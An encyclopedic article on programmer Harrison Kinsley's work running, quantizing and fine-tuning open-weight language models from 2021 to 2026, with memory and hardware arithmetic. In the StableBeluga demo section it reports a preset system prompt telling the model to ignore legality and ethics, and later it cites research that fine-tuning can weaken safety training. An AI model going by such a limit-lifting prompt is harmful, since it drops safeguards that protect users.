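# Harrison Kinsley's work with open-weight language models and fine-tuning

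## Running open-weight models in 2023

Harrison Kinsley teaches programming on the YouTube channel sentdex and its companion website, pythonprogramming.net. According to the channel description reproduced on upcarta's *sentdex* page, he has made about a thousand videos, including Python tutorials on machine learning, finance, robotics and game development. He and Daniel Kukieła wrote *Neural Networks from Scratch in Python*, which shows how to build neural networks without the usual machine-learning libraries. Since 2023 he has run large language models on hardware he controls or rents, and has fine-tuned some of them, meaning he trained them further on smaller datasets he chose. He publishes models, datasets and demos as Sentdex on Hugging Face, a site for sharing them.

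A language model is a fairly short program plus a very large file of parameters, or weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. In 2023 OpenAI kept the weights of GPT-4 on its own servers and charged customers by the token, a word or piece of a word. Developers of open-weight models let anyone download the file. Kang and Lyons (2023) wrote that October, in *A Guide into Open-Source Large Language Models and Fine-Tuning Techniques*, that closed models usually performed better, while open models cost nothing beyond the machine to run them on and users could modify their weights.

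Kang and Lyons wrote "open source", as most people did. Christopher Brooks points out in *Open Source LLMs* that the phrase has an agreed definition for software but no clear one for language models. The narrower term "open-weight" covers the parameters, whether or not the developer also releases the training data and code.

### GPyT, a model from scratch

Kinsley had already tried training a language model. In about 2021 he made GPyT, the Generative Python Transformer, which continues Python code that a user types in. In *The Github Copilot you have at home*, his write-up on pythonprogramming.net, he says he used about 80 GB of Python code and a DGX Station A100, an Nvidia workstation with four graphics processors (GPUs) that have 80 GB of memory each. He finished two passes over the data before he lost access to the machine. GPyT uses the design of GPT-2, which OpenAI introduced in 2019.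 According to his Hugging Face model card, *GPyT*, he trained it from scratch rather than fine-tuning an existing model. It reads at most 1,024 tokens at a time. The weights he posted there fill 516 MB, which at four bytes per parameter is a little under 130 million parameters, few enough to run without a GPU.

Kinsley showed both good and bad results. From the single word "import", the model produced a plausible set of Python imports and the start of a test file, then repeated lines and padding. It did better when given a comment. After "array math" it imported NumPy, and after "build website" it imported Flask, both sensible choices. Given the beginning of an image classifier, it added a convolutional layer, a flattening step and a ten-class output as he asked for each in turn. The model repeated itself so often that he wrote a small function to cut the output at the first duplicate line.

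Kinsley considered GPyT a massive improvement on his best effort from three years earlier, but not a marketable product. He recognized that GPT-3, OpenAI's much larger successor to GPT-2, wrote better code, but said he had "absolutely no way to create a GPT3 variant". Even with a borrowed workstation with 320 GB of GPU memory, he had been able to train only a small GPT-2. To work with a much larger model, he needed someone else to pay for its training and release it for free.

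### LLaMA, Falcon and Llama 2

Large models with public weights existed before 2023. BLOOM, from the research collaboration BigScience, had 176 billion parameters and took up 352 GB in full. Kinsley published a repository of examples for it in about 2022, listed by SourcePulse as *BLOOM_Examples*. In January 2023, the software developer Simon Willison tried Petals, a system that splits BLOOM across many volunteers' computers, and called models of BLOOM's class far too big for a single machine at home.

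Meta's LLaMA, released on February 24, 2023, was a better fit for an individual. Its sizes ranged from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters (7B to 65B), and the smallest could run on ordinary computers. Meta offered the weights only to researchers who applied, for noncommercial use, but copies were circulating on file-sharing networks within about a week. On March 11, in *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment*, Willison (2023) predicted that unless Meta relaxed the license, LLaMA would end up as proof that language models could run on consumer hardware rather than as a foundation people built on. The next day a programmer, Artem Andreenko, got LLaMA running on a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist's computer about the size of a bank card.

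Falcon was the first model to address the licensing complaint. The Technology Innovation Institute (TII) in Abu Dhabi released the 40B version in May. Under the initial terms, companies owed a 10% fee on revenue above $1 million, and TII counted models trained on Falcon's outputs as derivative works. TII soon switched to Apache 2.0, a standard software license that allows free commercial use. *Falcon Ascends*, a report from the education company DeepLearning.AI, noted that Falcon had also edged past LLaMA to the top of Hugging Face's leaderboard for open models.

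That ranking has not held up well. The *Falcon-40B* page from Epoch AI, a research group, gives Falcon 91 points on an index for comparing models across many benchmarks, against 102 for a LLaMA model from three months earlier and 122 for GPT-4. On BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, Falcon scored 37% and LLaMA 58%. So the more important advance was probably Falcon's license, which let businesses legally adapt and sell the model. Wolfe, in *Falcon*, found high-quality open base models especially enticing because fine-tuning starts from a base model.

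Then in July Meta relaxed its terms. Llama 2 came in 7B, 13B and 70B versions under a license that, according to SkyPilot's *Llama-2* guide, authorizes commercial use. People still had to apply for the download, and companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed separate permission. Neither condition was much of an obstacle for someone in Kinsley's position. His published work from that summer follows Llama 2, and none of the nineteen models on his Hugging Face account has Falcon in its name.

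### How much memory a model needs

After the license, the main obstacle was GPU memory. A GPU works fastest when it holds all of a model's weights in its own memory, and the space they need is easy to work out:

memory in GB = parameters in billions × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers usually released weights at 16 bits, or two bytes, each. In *Intro to Large Language Models*, Willison repeats an example from researcher Andrej Karpathy's video lecture of the same name, in which 70 billion parameters at two bytes each take up a 140 GB file. Storing each weight in 4 bits cuts the file to a quarter of that size.

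| Model | Weights at 16 bits | Weights at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B or Llama 2 7B | 14 GB | 3.5 GB |
| Falcon 40B | 80 GB | 20 GB |
| Llama 2 70B | 140 GB | 35 GB |
| BLOOM 176B | 352 GB | 88 GB |

The largest consumer graphics cards of 2023 had 24 GB of memory. A 7B model fit on one at full precision, Falcon 40B fit only at 4 bits, with little to spare, and Llama 2 70B did not fit. Pinecone's *Llama 2* tutorial said the 70B model needed at least 35 GB even after compression, which ruled out almost every GPU except the A100, a data-center GPU whose basic version had 40 GB.

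The compression is called quantization. The software takes a small block of weights, divides them all by the largest magnitude among them, and replaces each result with the nearest entry in a short fixed table. Suppose the table has four entries, −1, −0.3, 0.3 and 1, so two bits can identify each one, and the block holds the weights 0.08, −0.02, 0.03 and −0.07. Dividing by 0.08 gives 1, −0.25, 0.375 and −0.875. The nearest entries are 1, −0.3, 0.3 and −1. The computer stores their positions in the table and the scale factor, 0.08. To use the weights, it multiplies the entries by 0.08 and gets 0.08, −0.024, 0.024 and −0.08. Every weight but the first is now slightly wrong. A 4-bit table has sixteen entries, so the errors are smaller, and a large model usually suffers only a modest loss of quality.

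Kinsley used NF4, a 4-bit format introduced in May 2023 with QLoRA, a low-memory fine-tuning method. NF4's sixteen values lie closer together near zero, where most of a model's weights are. He also switched on "double quantization", which compresses the scale factors stored with the weights. With one 32-bit factor for every 64 weights, the factors of a 70B model take up about 4.4 GB, which double quantization reduces to about 1.1 GB. On a 40 GB card that already holds 35 GB of weights, that difference could determine whether the model runs.

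Most of the remaining memory goes to context, the text the model is working on. To avoid repeating work, the model keeps two lists of numbers for every token in each of its layers. Llama 2 7B has 32 layers and lists of 4,096 numbers, so at 16 bits one token takes 2 × 32 × 4,096 × 2 bytes, or about half a megabyte. A conversation of 2,048 tokens therefore takes a little over 1 GB, and memory use grows in proportion to the length of the context. Jetstream, a cloud service for academic researchers, reports that a later 8B model stored at between three and four bits uses about 8 GB, roughly double what the weights alone would need, and advises users to keep another couple of gigabytes free.

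### The StableBeluga demos

In August 2023 Kinsley built two public chat demos using *Stable Beluga 2*, which has 70 billion parameters, and *Stable Beluga 7B*, which has 7 billion. Both are Llama 2 models that Stability AI fine-tuned to follow instructions. The company describes their training data as "Orca style", after a Microsoft project that trained a smaller model on step-by-step explanations from a larger one.

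The 70B demo came first. In the commit history of *StableBeluga2-70B-Chat* (Sentdex, 2023), the main program first appears on August 2, about two weeks after the release of Llama 2, and the last commit is from August 15. The 7B demo is dated August 23 on Kinsley's Hugging Face profile.

The code for his smaller demo, *StableBeluga2 7B Chat* on Hugging Face, differs little from that of the larger one. It still contains the line that selects the 70B model, now disabled, followed by the line for the 7B model with the comment "the lil guy". The program loads the weights in NF4 and converts them back to 16 bits for the calculations. Each time a visitor sends a message, the program combines the system prompt (the standing instructions to the model), all earlier turns and the new message into one text, and shows the reply as the model generates it.

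Kinsley warned visitors that the model sometimes returned an empty reply and sometimes failed to stop. For both faults he suggested the retry button, which had a fair chance of working because the program picks each token partly at random. The program also limits the conversation and reply to a combined 2,048 tokens, so longer chats leave less room for an answer.

Visitors could write their own system prompt or pick one of seven. Most were jokes, such as a 1950s New York gangster and an assistant that steers every conversation towards Kinsley's book. The last instructed the model to answer every question without worrying about legality, morals or ethics. The system prompt in Stability AI's sample code is nearly the opposite, instructing the model to be safe and do nothing illegal. A system prompt does not erase what a model learned in training, and Kinsley posted no record of how StableBeluga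 responded to the last prompt. But whoever runs an open-weight model writes its system prompt, and the developer cannot enforce its own.

The demo's description credits Lambda Cloud, a company that rents out GPUs by the hour, which suggests that Kinsley didn't run the models on a machine at home. The description doesn't name the GPU. Renting was cheap for small models. In July 2023, Lambda advertised a 24 GB A10 at $0.60 an hour for fine-tuning Llama 2. A 4-bit 7B model would have left most of that card's memory free, while the 70B model needed a larger GPU or several GPUs.

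Other people soon reused the 7B version. One user changed a single setting in Kinsley's *StableBeluga-7B-Chat* so that it would run on Google Colab, a service that provides GPUs through the browser. A group building chatbots for the messaging platform Discord copied the whole demo on Hugging Face under the same name and ran it on one T4, a data-center card from 2018 with 16 GB of memory. The copy's code keeps Kinsley's 4-bit settings. At 16 bits, the weights alone would have taken 14 GB, leaving little memory for a conversation. Kinsley's two demos now show only a runtime error, though the models they used do not depend on his pages.

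Kinsley gave no speeds for either demo. Willison relayed a report that BLOOMZ-7B1, a BLOOM model about the same size as StableBeluga 7B, generated 16 tokens a second on an Apple M1 Pro laptop, which is faster than most people read. This gives a rough idea of what small models could do on personal hardware that year, but the model and machine were different from those in Kinsley's demos.

StableBeluga 7B has more than fifty times as many parameters as GPyT, from two years earlier, and it can hold a conversation, whereas GPyT could only continue a piece of code. Kinsley had assembled 80 GB of data and used a four-GPU workstation to make GPyT, but to run StableBeluga he only had to write a program of about 5 KB. He also no longer controlled what the model was trained on, since Meta had chosen the original training data and Stability AI had chosen the fine-tuning examples.

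Open-weight models did not yet meet all of Kinsley's needs. He built TermGPT, another project from 2023, on GPT-4 through OpenAI's paid service. A user describes a task in plain English, and the model proposes terminal commands, which run only after the user approves them. According to SourcePulse's entry on the project, Kinsley left support for open models to future work.

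## Fine-tuning Llama 2 and a Mistral-based model, August 2023 to March 2024

Kinsley's two chat demos used models that Stability AI had fine-tuned. For his next project, he fine-tuned a model himself, WSB-GPT, and released it in 7B and 13B versions. It imitates the users of r/wallstreetbets, a Reddit forum where people post risky stock trades and crude jokes. *Sentdex/WSB-GPT-7B* (2023), a listing by Featherless, a company that hosts open models, dates the 7B version to August 31, 2023, eight days after his second demo.

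Fine-tuning a model can take many times more memory than running it. Kinsley avoided this by using QLoRA, a method then about three months old.

### The memory cost of training

In each training step, the software gives the model some text, measures how badly the model predicted each next token, and calculates a gradient for every parameter, which is how much the error would change if that parameter increased slightly. An optimizer then uses the gradients to adjust the parameters. The usual optimizer, Adam, keeps a running average of each parameter's gradients and another of their squares, and uses both to decide how much to adjust that parameter.

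According to a guide to fine-tuning on consumer hardware from PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, each parameter needs 2 bytes of memory for the weight, 2 for the gradient and 12 for the optimizer. The optimizer's 12 bytes hold Adam's two averages, at 4 bytes each, and a more precise 4-byte copy of the weight, because many adjustments are too small to change a weight stored in 16 bits. At 16 bytes per parameter, a 7B model needs 112 GB and a 13B model needs 208 GB, not counting the intermediate results of each calculation. The largest GPUs in common use had 80 GB.

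### LoRA and QLoRA

Microsoft researchers introduced LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, in 2021. It avoids most of this cost by leaving the original weights alone. A language model keeps most of its weights in large matrices, or grids of numbers. For a matrix W, LoRA adds two much smaller matrices, A and B, and trains only those:

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

The rank, r, is the number of columns in B and of rows in A. The user also picks α, a constant that sets the strength of the change.

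Many of the matrices in Llama 2 7B have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16.8 million weights. At rank 8, B is 4,096 × 8 and A is 8 × 4,096. Together they have 65,536 numbers, or 0.39% as many as W. Multiplying B by A gives a 4,096 × 4,096 grid, so LoRA can alter every weight in W, but not independently. Suppose the rank is 1, B is the column (1, 2, 0) and A is the row (0.1, 0, −0.2). The product has the rows (0.1, 0, −0.2), (0.2, 0, −0.4) and (0, 0, 0), each a multiple of A. A higher rank lets the update add together more grids like this one, but there are more numbers to train. B usually starts as all zeros, so the model begins training with its original behavior.

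This saves memory because the gradients and optimizer now cover only A and B. The frozen weights of a 7B model still take 14 GB at 16 bits, which QLoRA reduces by storing them in 4-bit form. It uses NF4 and double quantization, both of which Kinsley had already used in his demos. It also uses a "paged" optimizer, which moves data into the computer's ordinary memory when GPU memory use spikes. The trained matrices, together called the adapter, stay at higher precision.

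In PyTorch's worked example for a 7B model, the adapter has about 20 million parameters, 0.29% as many as the model. At 14 bytes each, these parameters need less than 0.3 GB of memory. PyTorch estimates that the whole setup, including the 4-bit model, needs around 4.5 GB. Intermediate results raise that to about 7 GB for texts of 512 tokens and 10 GB for texts of 1,024 tokens, both of which fit on a 16 GB card.

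The QLoRA paper also describes fine-tuning a 65B model on a single 48 GB GPU. Ordinary fine-tuning of a model that size takes more than 780 GB of memory, according to the documentation for FinLoRA, a project that tests LoRA methods on financial text. That is 12 bytes per parameter rather than 16, probably because the figure excludes the extra copy of the weights.

Training so few numbers could limit what a model learns. PyTorch describes LoRA's results as comparable to those of full fine-tuning. John Schulman and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab found in *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) that this held for small and medium-sized datasets, but that LoRA fell behind when a dataset contained more information than the adapter could store. LoRA also did worse when they attached adapters only to the attention layers, the parts of the model that relate tokens to one another. PyTorch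 calls that the typical practice, whereas QLoRA's developers put adapters in every layer. Kinsley's dataset was small, so he probably lost little by not training the whole model.

### WSB-GPT

Kinsley built his training data from Reddit comments from about 2017 and 2018. For the first version, *wsb_reddit_v001*, he paired comments with replies, required at least five votes, and did no other cleaning. He trained WSB-GPT on the second version, *wsb_reddit_v002*, a 28.2 MB file. It contains at least 100,000 examples, so a comment and its reply together average at most 282 characters, or around fifty words. GPyT's training data had been nearly three thousand times larger.

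In his *Model Card for WSB-GPT-13B*, Kinsley says he started from Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta had already trained to hold a conversation. Each training example has a heading followed by a comment, a second heading followed by the reply, and a line that marks the end. To use the model, a person puts a comment under the first heading, and the model writes the reply under the second. The 7B card, which the Hugging Face user Tsunemoto reproduced in *WSB-GPT-7B Quantized in GGUF*, differs only in the model's size.

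Kinsley trained both versions of WSB-GPT on a cloud machine at Lambda with one H100, a data-center GPU with 80 GB of memory. Lambda provided the computing time. By PyTorch's figures, the 7B version would have fit on a consumer card. The method was already public and training took only a few hours, but Kinsley needed days to learn how to get the software working. He thanked another developer for answering his "silly questions about QLoRA", and several GitHub users for code.

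Kinsley never solved the problem of making WSB-GPT stop at the end of a reply. A chat model normally ends its reply with a special token, and the software stops when that token appears. Kinsley couldn't get WSB-GPT to produce Llama's usual one, so it kept writing. The model did learn to write an ordinary piece of text as a marker, the word END after three hash signs. His sample code lets the model run to a limit of 128 tokens, including the prompt, then discards everything after the first END. He said this was not ideal and that he might fix it later. He had dealt with GPyT's repeated lines in much the same way.

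Kinsley didn't identify the cause. A common cause is training software that treats the stop token as padding, the filler added to make short examples as long as the others. The software ignores padding when it measures errors, so the model doesn't learn to produce the token. Writing the end marker as ordinary text would avoid this problem, which is consistent with what Kinsley saw, but he published too little about his training setup to confirm that this was the cause.

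He also warned that the model could be offensive. It tended to use at least three words that were popular on the forum at the time but much less acceptable elsewhere. Kinsley considered removing or replacing them in the training data, but left open whether he would. He didn't know how the fine-tuning had affected Llama 2's other languages, and asked users to tell him.

He published the 13B model in his *WSB-GPT-13B* repository both as an adapter, in its own folder, and as complete weights. The complete weights take up about 26 GB, the size of 13 billion parameters at 16 bits. To make these, he merged the adapter into the base model. The software calculates (α/r)BA once for each matrix, adds it to W and saves the sum. A merged model runs at the same speed as the base model and needs no special software. An adapter is far smaller, but using it also requires a copy of Llama 2.

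Kinsley marked both models as Apache 2.0, though the merged files contain weights that Meta released under its own license. Tsunemoto converted the 7B version to GGUF, a format for running quantized models on ordinary computers.

Kinsley also made a video on the method, "QLoRA is all you need". ChatTube's *Enhancing AI Conversations*, a machine-written summary of the video, puts the 7B model's adapter at 160 MB. That is plausible, since a rank-16 adapter on all the main matrices of Llama 2 7B has about 40 million numbers, which take up 160 MB at four bytes each. The merged weights would be more than eighty times that size, so someone could keep one copy of the base model and switch between dozens of adapters instead of storing a full model for each.

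### BakLLaVA-1-FT

Kinsley's Hugging Face account includes one model linked to Mistral 7B, an open-weight model that the French company Mistral AI released in September 2023. He last updated his model, BakLLaVA-1-FT, on October 24, 2023, the day after a group called SkunkworksAI updated its own model, BakLLaVA-1.

SkunkworksAI's *BakLLaVA-1* combines Mistral 7B with LLaVA 1.5, a design that lets a language model answer questions about pictures. One network turns the image into lists of numbers, and a small connecting network converts them into the form the language model uses for tokens. SkunkworksAI reported that a Mistral 7B base beat Llama 2 13B on several benchmarks. That made Mistral attractive to someone short of GPU memory, since it has about half as many parameters.

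Kinsley's role is unclear. "FT" normally stands for "fine-tuned", but SkunkworksAI also used the exact name BakLLaVA-1-FT for its training dataset. Kinsley's Hugging Face profile lists him as a member of the group, so he may have uploaded a copy of shared work, or a test, rather than a model he trained. The repository is weak evidence that he fine-tuned Mistral, and the other fine-tuned language models on his account use Llama 2.

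### Walls1337bot

In early 2024 Kinsley returned to r/wallstreetbets with Walls1337bot, which he described as an attempt at a "multi-turn, multi-speaker model". WSB-GPT had been trained on single comments, each paired with one reply, but a Reddit thread can contain many replies from several people. Walls1337bot's prompt begins with a line that opens the conversation, then numbers the other speakers and labels the model's own turns with its name to show who wrote each turn.

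He needed new data for this. On the page for *WSB-003.001*, he listed three filters: a minimum overall score of 3, at least two conversational turns, and no more than 7,500 characters. He put the settings for later datasets in their file names. *WSB-003.003* has a minimum score of 7 and a minimum length of 2, and is 140 MB. For *WSB-003.004*, he raised the minimum length to 5, and the file is 41.4 MB.

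The length in those names almost certainly counts turns, as in the first dataset. Raising the minimum from 2 to 5 shrank Kinsley's file by 70%, but it would have removed hardly any text if the length counted characters or words. The stricter filter kept only the longer conversations he wanted the model to imitate.

*WSB-003.005* has the same two settings, but its file name ends in "002" and it is even smaller, at 34.9 MB. Kinsley didn't explain the change, but he may have fixed a formatting error, because Hugging Face recognized this file as JSON and didn't list a format for the previous one. The new file has fewer than 100,000 conversations, so they average at least 349 characters, compared with at most 282 for the pairs used to train WSB-GPT.

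Another of Kinsley's videos, "Building an LLM Fine-Tuning Dataset", probably covers the overall process. Class Central's chapter list for the video starts with places to get old Reddit comments: torrents, the Internet Archive and BigQuery, Google's service for searching very large tables. Kinsley then unpacks the files, recombines them by forum, builds conversations in a database and exports "customized training json files" before training with QLoRA. Class Central doesn't date the video or mention Walls1337bot, but the exported files sound much like the filtered datasets.

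Kinsley put twelve versions of Walls1337bot on Hugging Face, six for each of the last two datasets. A typical name is *Walls1337bot-Llama2-7B-003.005.5000*, in which "003.005" identifies the dataset. The final number, which ranges from 200 to 5000, is most likely the number of training steps (updates to the adapter), since training software commonly labels checkpoints that way. The dates also fit, since for the last dataset he updated versions 200 to 2000 on March 1, version 2600 on March 2 and version 5000 on March 3. He didn't say how many conversations went into each step, so the numbers don't show how many times the model went through the data.

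Publishing so many checkpoints was practical because Kinsley uploaded adapters. Twelve merged 7B models would have taken up about 168 GB, while twelve adapters of the size in ChatTube's summary would need less than 2 GB. Comparing checkpoints is useful because an early one may barely have picked up the forum's tone, while a model trained for too long may start to memorize particular comments. Kinsley gave no scores or sample conversations on the cards for versions 003.004.700 and 003.005.5000, so an outsider would have to run the models to find the best one. As of mid-2024, Walls1337bot-Llama2-7B-003.004.500 couldn't be tested this way because it had a model card but no weights.

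Kinsley wrote on the series' model cards, "Probably don't use this model, I'm just tinkering". Version 5000 is still the most recent model on his account.

### Style and ability

These models clearly write differently from Llama 2 Chat, but Kinsley published no test in which they did anything better. His one example for WSB-GPT suggests a change of style. Asked how the stock market actually works, the model answered, "You sell when you are up and buy when you are down." This is convincing as a forum reply but poor as an explanation, because it leaves out companies, shares and exchanges, all of which Llama 2 Chat would probably have covered. The same example appears on both cards, so it does not show what the larger model gained from its extra 6 billion parameters.

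Fine-tuning on this kind of data should change a model's style. In *14 items tagged "fine-tuning"*, Willison quotes guidance that the technique suits specialized tasks or styles better than factual recall. He also links to a similar project by Izzy Miller, who fine-tuned LLaMA on seven years of group chat with five college friends to simulate their conversations. Like Kinsley, Miller wanted a model that talked in a particular way, and old messages are a good source for that.

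Fine-tuning can also add abilities. BakLLaVA-1 can answer questions about images, which Mistral 7B cannot, but SkunkworksAI added components to handle the images and trained on about 1.2 million examples, along with private data. The data limited Kinsley's models, because a model can't learn much about finance from fifty-word exchanges between anonymous traders. LoRA probably didn't hold them back. Walls1337bot comes closest to a new skill, because it had to follow several speakers at once, but Kinsley didn't report how well it did this.

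WSB-GPT met Kinsley's own goals. On the model card, he wrote that he intended it as a fun chatbot and a way to learn more about QLoRA, and he advised against using it for anything else. He hoped for models "with a little more character", and didn't claim that WSB-GPT was more knowledgeable or useful than Llama 2 Chat.

Besides the risk of offensive words that he warned about, fine-tuning the model to take on a new character may have weakened its safety training. Qi and colleagues found in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) that further training can do this to a chat model even when the data is harmless.

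## Local hardware and larger open models, 2024 to 2026

Less is documented about Kinsley's work with open-weight models after Walls1337bot, and the available records describe him running models rather than training them. These models are also much larger. GLM-5.2, which he reportedly ran on his own machine in 2026, has more than a hundred times as many parameters as Llama 2 7B.

### Kinsley's machines

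The best-documented machine is a workstation from Puget Systems, an American company that builds computers to order. Puget Systems' *Partnership with Harrison Kinsley* lists an Intel Xeon W-3365 processor, 1,024 GB of system memory and two RTX 3090s, consumer graphics cards with 24 GB each. The two cards can hold a 4-bit version of Llama 2 70B. The page is undated, but Intel released the processor in 2021. The company calls the arrangement a partnership and doesn't give a price or say whether Kinsley paid. The earlier collaborations it lists include teaching a robot dog to walk, but none involve language models.

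Comino, which makes liquid-cooled workstations, has also used Kinsley's name in its marketing. Its sponsored post on AnandTech, *Comino Grando RM Multi-GPU Workstations Offer Unmatched Performance and Quality* (2022), lists sentdex among the influencers "blown away" by the Grando RM. Comino didn't say whether he owned or borrowed one, or which GPUs it had. TechPowerUp's *Summary and Conclusion* gives a price of €37,000 for a version with four RTX A6000s, professional cards with 48 GB of memory each.

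Kinsley's newest machine is less well documented. In a 2026 freeCodeCamp forum thread, *self-hosted open weight model is now as good as Claude Code*, a viewer describes a video in which Kinsley runs GLM-5.2 on a "$100,000 rig". The viewer doesn't list the GPUs or say who paid for them.

Kinsley's Hugging Face profile doesn't identify the machine either. In September 2026 it showed 62,376 TFLOPS (trillions of calculations per second). Users enter their own hardware and the site adds up the nominal speeds, so many combinations could produce the same total. A GPU's speed also depends on the precision of the calculations. An RTX 3090 has a nominal speed of about 36 TFLOPS at 32 bits, so reaching Kinsley's total would take around 1,750 of them. Nvidia advertises about 4,000 trillion calculations per second for its RTX PRO 6000 at 4 bits, so sixteen of those would be enough. The total doesn't show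 how much memory he has, which matters more for running a large model.

### GGUF and NVFP4

Kinsley's profile also shows that around June 2026 he liked a GGUF version of GLM-5.2 and posted in a discussion of GGUF files for another large model, MiniMax-M3. Later that summer he liked an NVFP4 version of GLM-5.3-Flash. This activity shows interest but doesn't establish that he ran the models. GLM-5.2 is the only one for which there is other evidence, the viewer's description of the video.

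GGUF is the file format of llama.cpp, a program that runs language models on many kinds of computer. A GGUF file contains the weights, the table that turns text into tokens, and the settings the program needs. It can store different parts of a model at different precisions, so the file's creator can use more bits for the weights that affect quality most. If the model doesn't fit in GPU memory, llama.cpp can keep the rest in ordinary memory, but the model then runs more slowly.

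NVFP4 is Nvidia's 4-bit number format. Each weight has a sign and one of eight magnitudes: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6. Every sixteen weights share an 8-bit scale factor, which brings the average to 4.5 bits per weight. Nvidia's newer cards can multiply these 4-bit numbers without the conversion to 16 bits that NF4 needed in Kinsley's 2023 demos. Nvidia's *How to Build a Multi-GPU AI PC* claims that 4-bit floating-point formats shrink models by 60–70% with quality near the original.

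Kinsley joined a discussion titled "What do you mean when you say EXPERIMENTAL GGUF". The GGUF files came from Unsloth, a company that makes tools for training and compressing open models. According to Unsloth's *MiniMax M3*, the GGUF version accepted only text, though the original model also takes images and video. It also didn't support the model's sparse attention, which reduces computation on long texts.

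Heavy compression can work well on a model this large. The Kaitchup, a newsletter about running AI cheaply, tested several versions of MiniMax-M3 and found that shrinking it from 852 GB to around 150 GB preserved most of its accuracy, though the smallest versions started to break down. Unsloth labels its smallest file, at 128 GB, "1-bit", but the file averages about 2.4 bits for each of the model's 428 billion parameters.

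### Why GLM-5.2 needs so much memory

The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2's weights on June 16, 2026, under the MIT license, which allows commercial use. Willison (2026), in *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*, gives the model's size as 753 billion parameters, with 40 billion active per token.

At 16 bits, the weights take up 753 × 16 ÷ 8 = 1,506 GB. At exactly 4 bits, they would take up 377 GB. *GLM-5.2*, an article on running the model at home, lists a common 4-bit version at about 476 GB and a 2-bit version at about 241 GB. These average 5.1 and 2.6 bits per parameter, more than the nominal 4 and 2, largely because quantized files include scale factors and keep some weights at higher precision.

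GLM-5.2 is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses few of its parameters to process each token, while an ordinary "dense" model uses all of them. Most of its layers contain many smaller networks, called experts, and a component called a router picks which ones process the current token. The router picks eight experts out of 256 in each of these layers, according to *I researched the practical GPU specs for GLM-5.2*, a Hugging Face user's post.

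The active parameters would take up only 20 GB at 4 bits, which would fit on a consumer card. But loading only those isn't practical, because the router selects experts again for every token. If it selected them uniformly at random, a particular expert would go unused for n tokens with probability (248/256)ⁿ, which is about 4% after 100 tokens. Real routers don't select at random, but even a short reply could use much of the model.

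The computer could leave the experts on a drive and fetch them as needed, but this would be very slow. The solid-state drive in Kinsley's Puget workstation reads about 7 GB per second, so fetching 20 GB would take nearly three seconds. In the worst case, the computer would have to do this for every token.

The design does reduce the work per token. A computer has to read the active weights from memory for each token it generates, and this usually limits its speed. GLM-5.2 has about a nineteenth as many weights to read as a dense model of its size, which makes it more realistic to keep them in ordinary memory. Kinsley's Puget workstation has more than enough memory for the 476 GB version, whose active weights take up about 25 GB. That memory can supply about 205 GB per second, so reading all the active weights from it would limit the machine to around eight tokens per second, and probably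 fewer in practice.

### What the hardware costs

The fastest consumer card, Nvidia's RTX 5090, has 32 GB of memory. *Open weight is great, local models are overrated*, a summary of a video by the programmer and YouTuber Theo, puts the card's resale price at around $4,300. The RTX PRO 6000 has a nearly identical chip and 96 GB of memory, for about $13,000. Theo's example of a high-end workstation has four of these cards and costs about $75,000.

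Computers with unified memory, which the processor and GPU share, offer more memory for the money but are slower. *You Probably Shouldn't Buy Local AI Hardware. I Did Anyway* describes a Dell workstation that costs more than $6,000 and has Nvidia's GB10 chip and 128 GB of unified memory. Nvidia sells its own GB10 computer, the DGX Spark, and owners can connect several of them.

| Hardware | GPU or unified memory | Approximate price | Versions of GLM-5.2 that fit |
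|---|---|---|---|
| One RTX 5090 | 32 GB | $4,300 | None |
| One GB10 computer | 128 GB | Over $6,000 | None |
| One RTX PRO 6000 | 96 GB | $13,000 | None |
| Four GB10 computers | 512 GB | Over $24,000 | 4-bit |
| Workstation with four RTX PRO 6000s | 384 GB | $75,000 | 2-bit, or a very small 4-bit file |
| Eight RTX PRO 6000s | 768 GB | $104,000 for the cards alone | 4-bit, with ample room for context |

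Kinsley's $100,000 would buy something near the bottom of this table, though nothing confirms that he has these cards. Prices also vary, and muellerzr's *The Workhorse is dead. Long live the Workhorse* lists four lower-power RTX PRO 6000s from eBay at $39,236. The other new parts bring the total to about $41,700.

Electricity is another obstacle. Eight full-power RTX PRO 6000s can draw 4.8 kilowatts, while a standard 15-amp American household circuit provides 1.8. StorageReview's *Comino Grando RTX PRO 6000 Review* covers a liquid-cooled machine that holds eight of the cards and can remove 6.5 kilowatts of heat. The machine is a current model from Comino, which advertised Kinsley's approval in 2022, but that doesn't show that he uses one.

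Having enough memory doesn't guarantee a useful speed. *GLM 5.2 local hardware requirements* collects users' reports for 4-bit versions of the model. Four DGX Sparks generated about 15 tokens per second, an Apple computer with 512 GB of unified memory generated 18.8, and two RTX PRO 6000s with 1 TB of ordinary memory generated 13–15. *Performance report UD-Q3_K_XL on RTX 5090 + 384GB DDR5* describes a 3-bit version on a cheaper setup, with one consumer card and 384 GB of ordinary memory. It ran at about 4 tokens per second, so a 2,000-token answer would take more than eight minutes.

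Coding agents, which read and edit a project's files on their own, also need to process a lot of text before they write anything. The machine with two RTX PRO 6000s processed input at 64 tokens per second, so 50,000 tokens of code would take it 13 minutes. The four DGX Sparks processed 450–512 tokens per second and would take less than two minutes. The Sparks could therefore be the better choice for coding agents, even though both setups generate text at about the same speed.

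### How accessible are capable models?

The viewer on freeCodeCamp understood Kinsley to be saying that GLM-5.2 could write code as well as Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI, and thought this would be "profoundly good news for devs". But few developers have $100,000 for a computer. In *The Era of Local AI May Finally Be Here*, Ackerman (2026) puts subscriptions to closed models at $20–$200 a month. At $200 a month, $100,000 would pay for more than 41 years of a subscription.

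Theo argues that buyers of cheaper machines must choose between plenty of memory with a weak GPU and a strong GPU with too little memory. The reported speeds mostly support him. DeepLearning.AI's *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* lists GLM-5.2's output speed as 103 tokens per second, presumably through a hosted service, more than five times the Apple computer's speed.

People can benefit from open weights without owning the hardware. Any company with suitable GPUs can run GLM-5.2 and charge for access, and a developer can rent a machine for a few hours, as Kinsley did with Lambda in 2023. This makes a model of GLM-5.2's size affordable to far more people, but they give up some advantages of running it on their own hardware. Users of a hosted service have to send it their code, and some have raised concerns about where Z.ai's own service stores data. Rented machines give users more control,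 but the data still leaves their premises.

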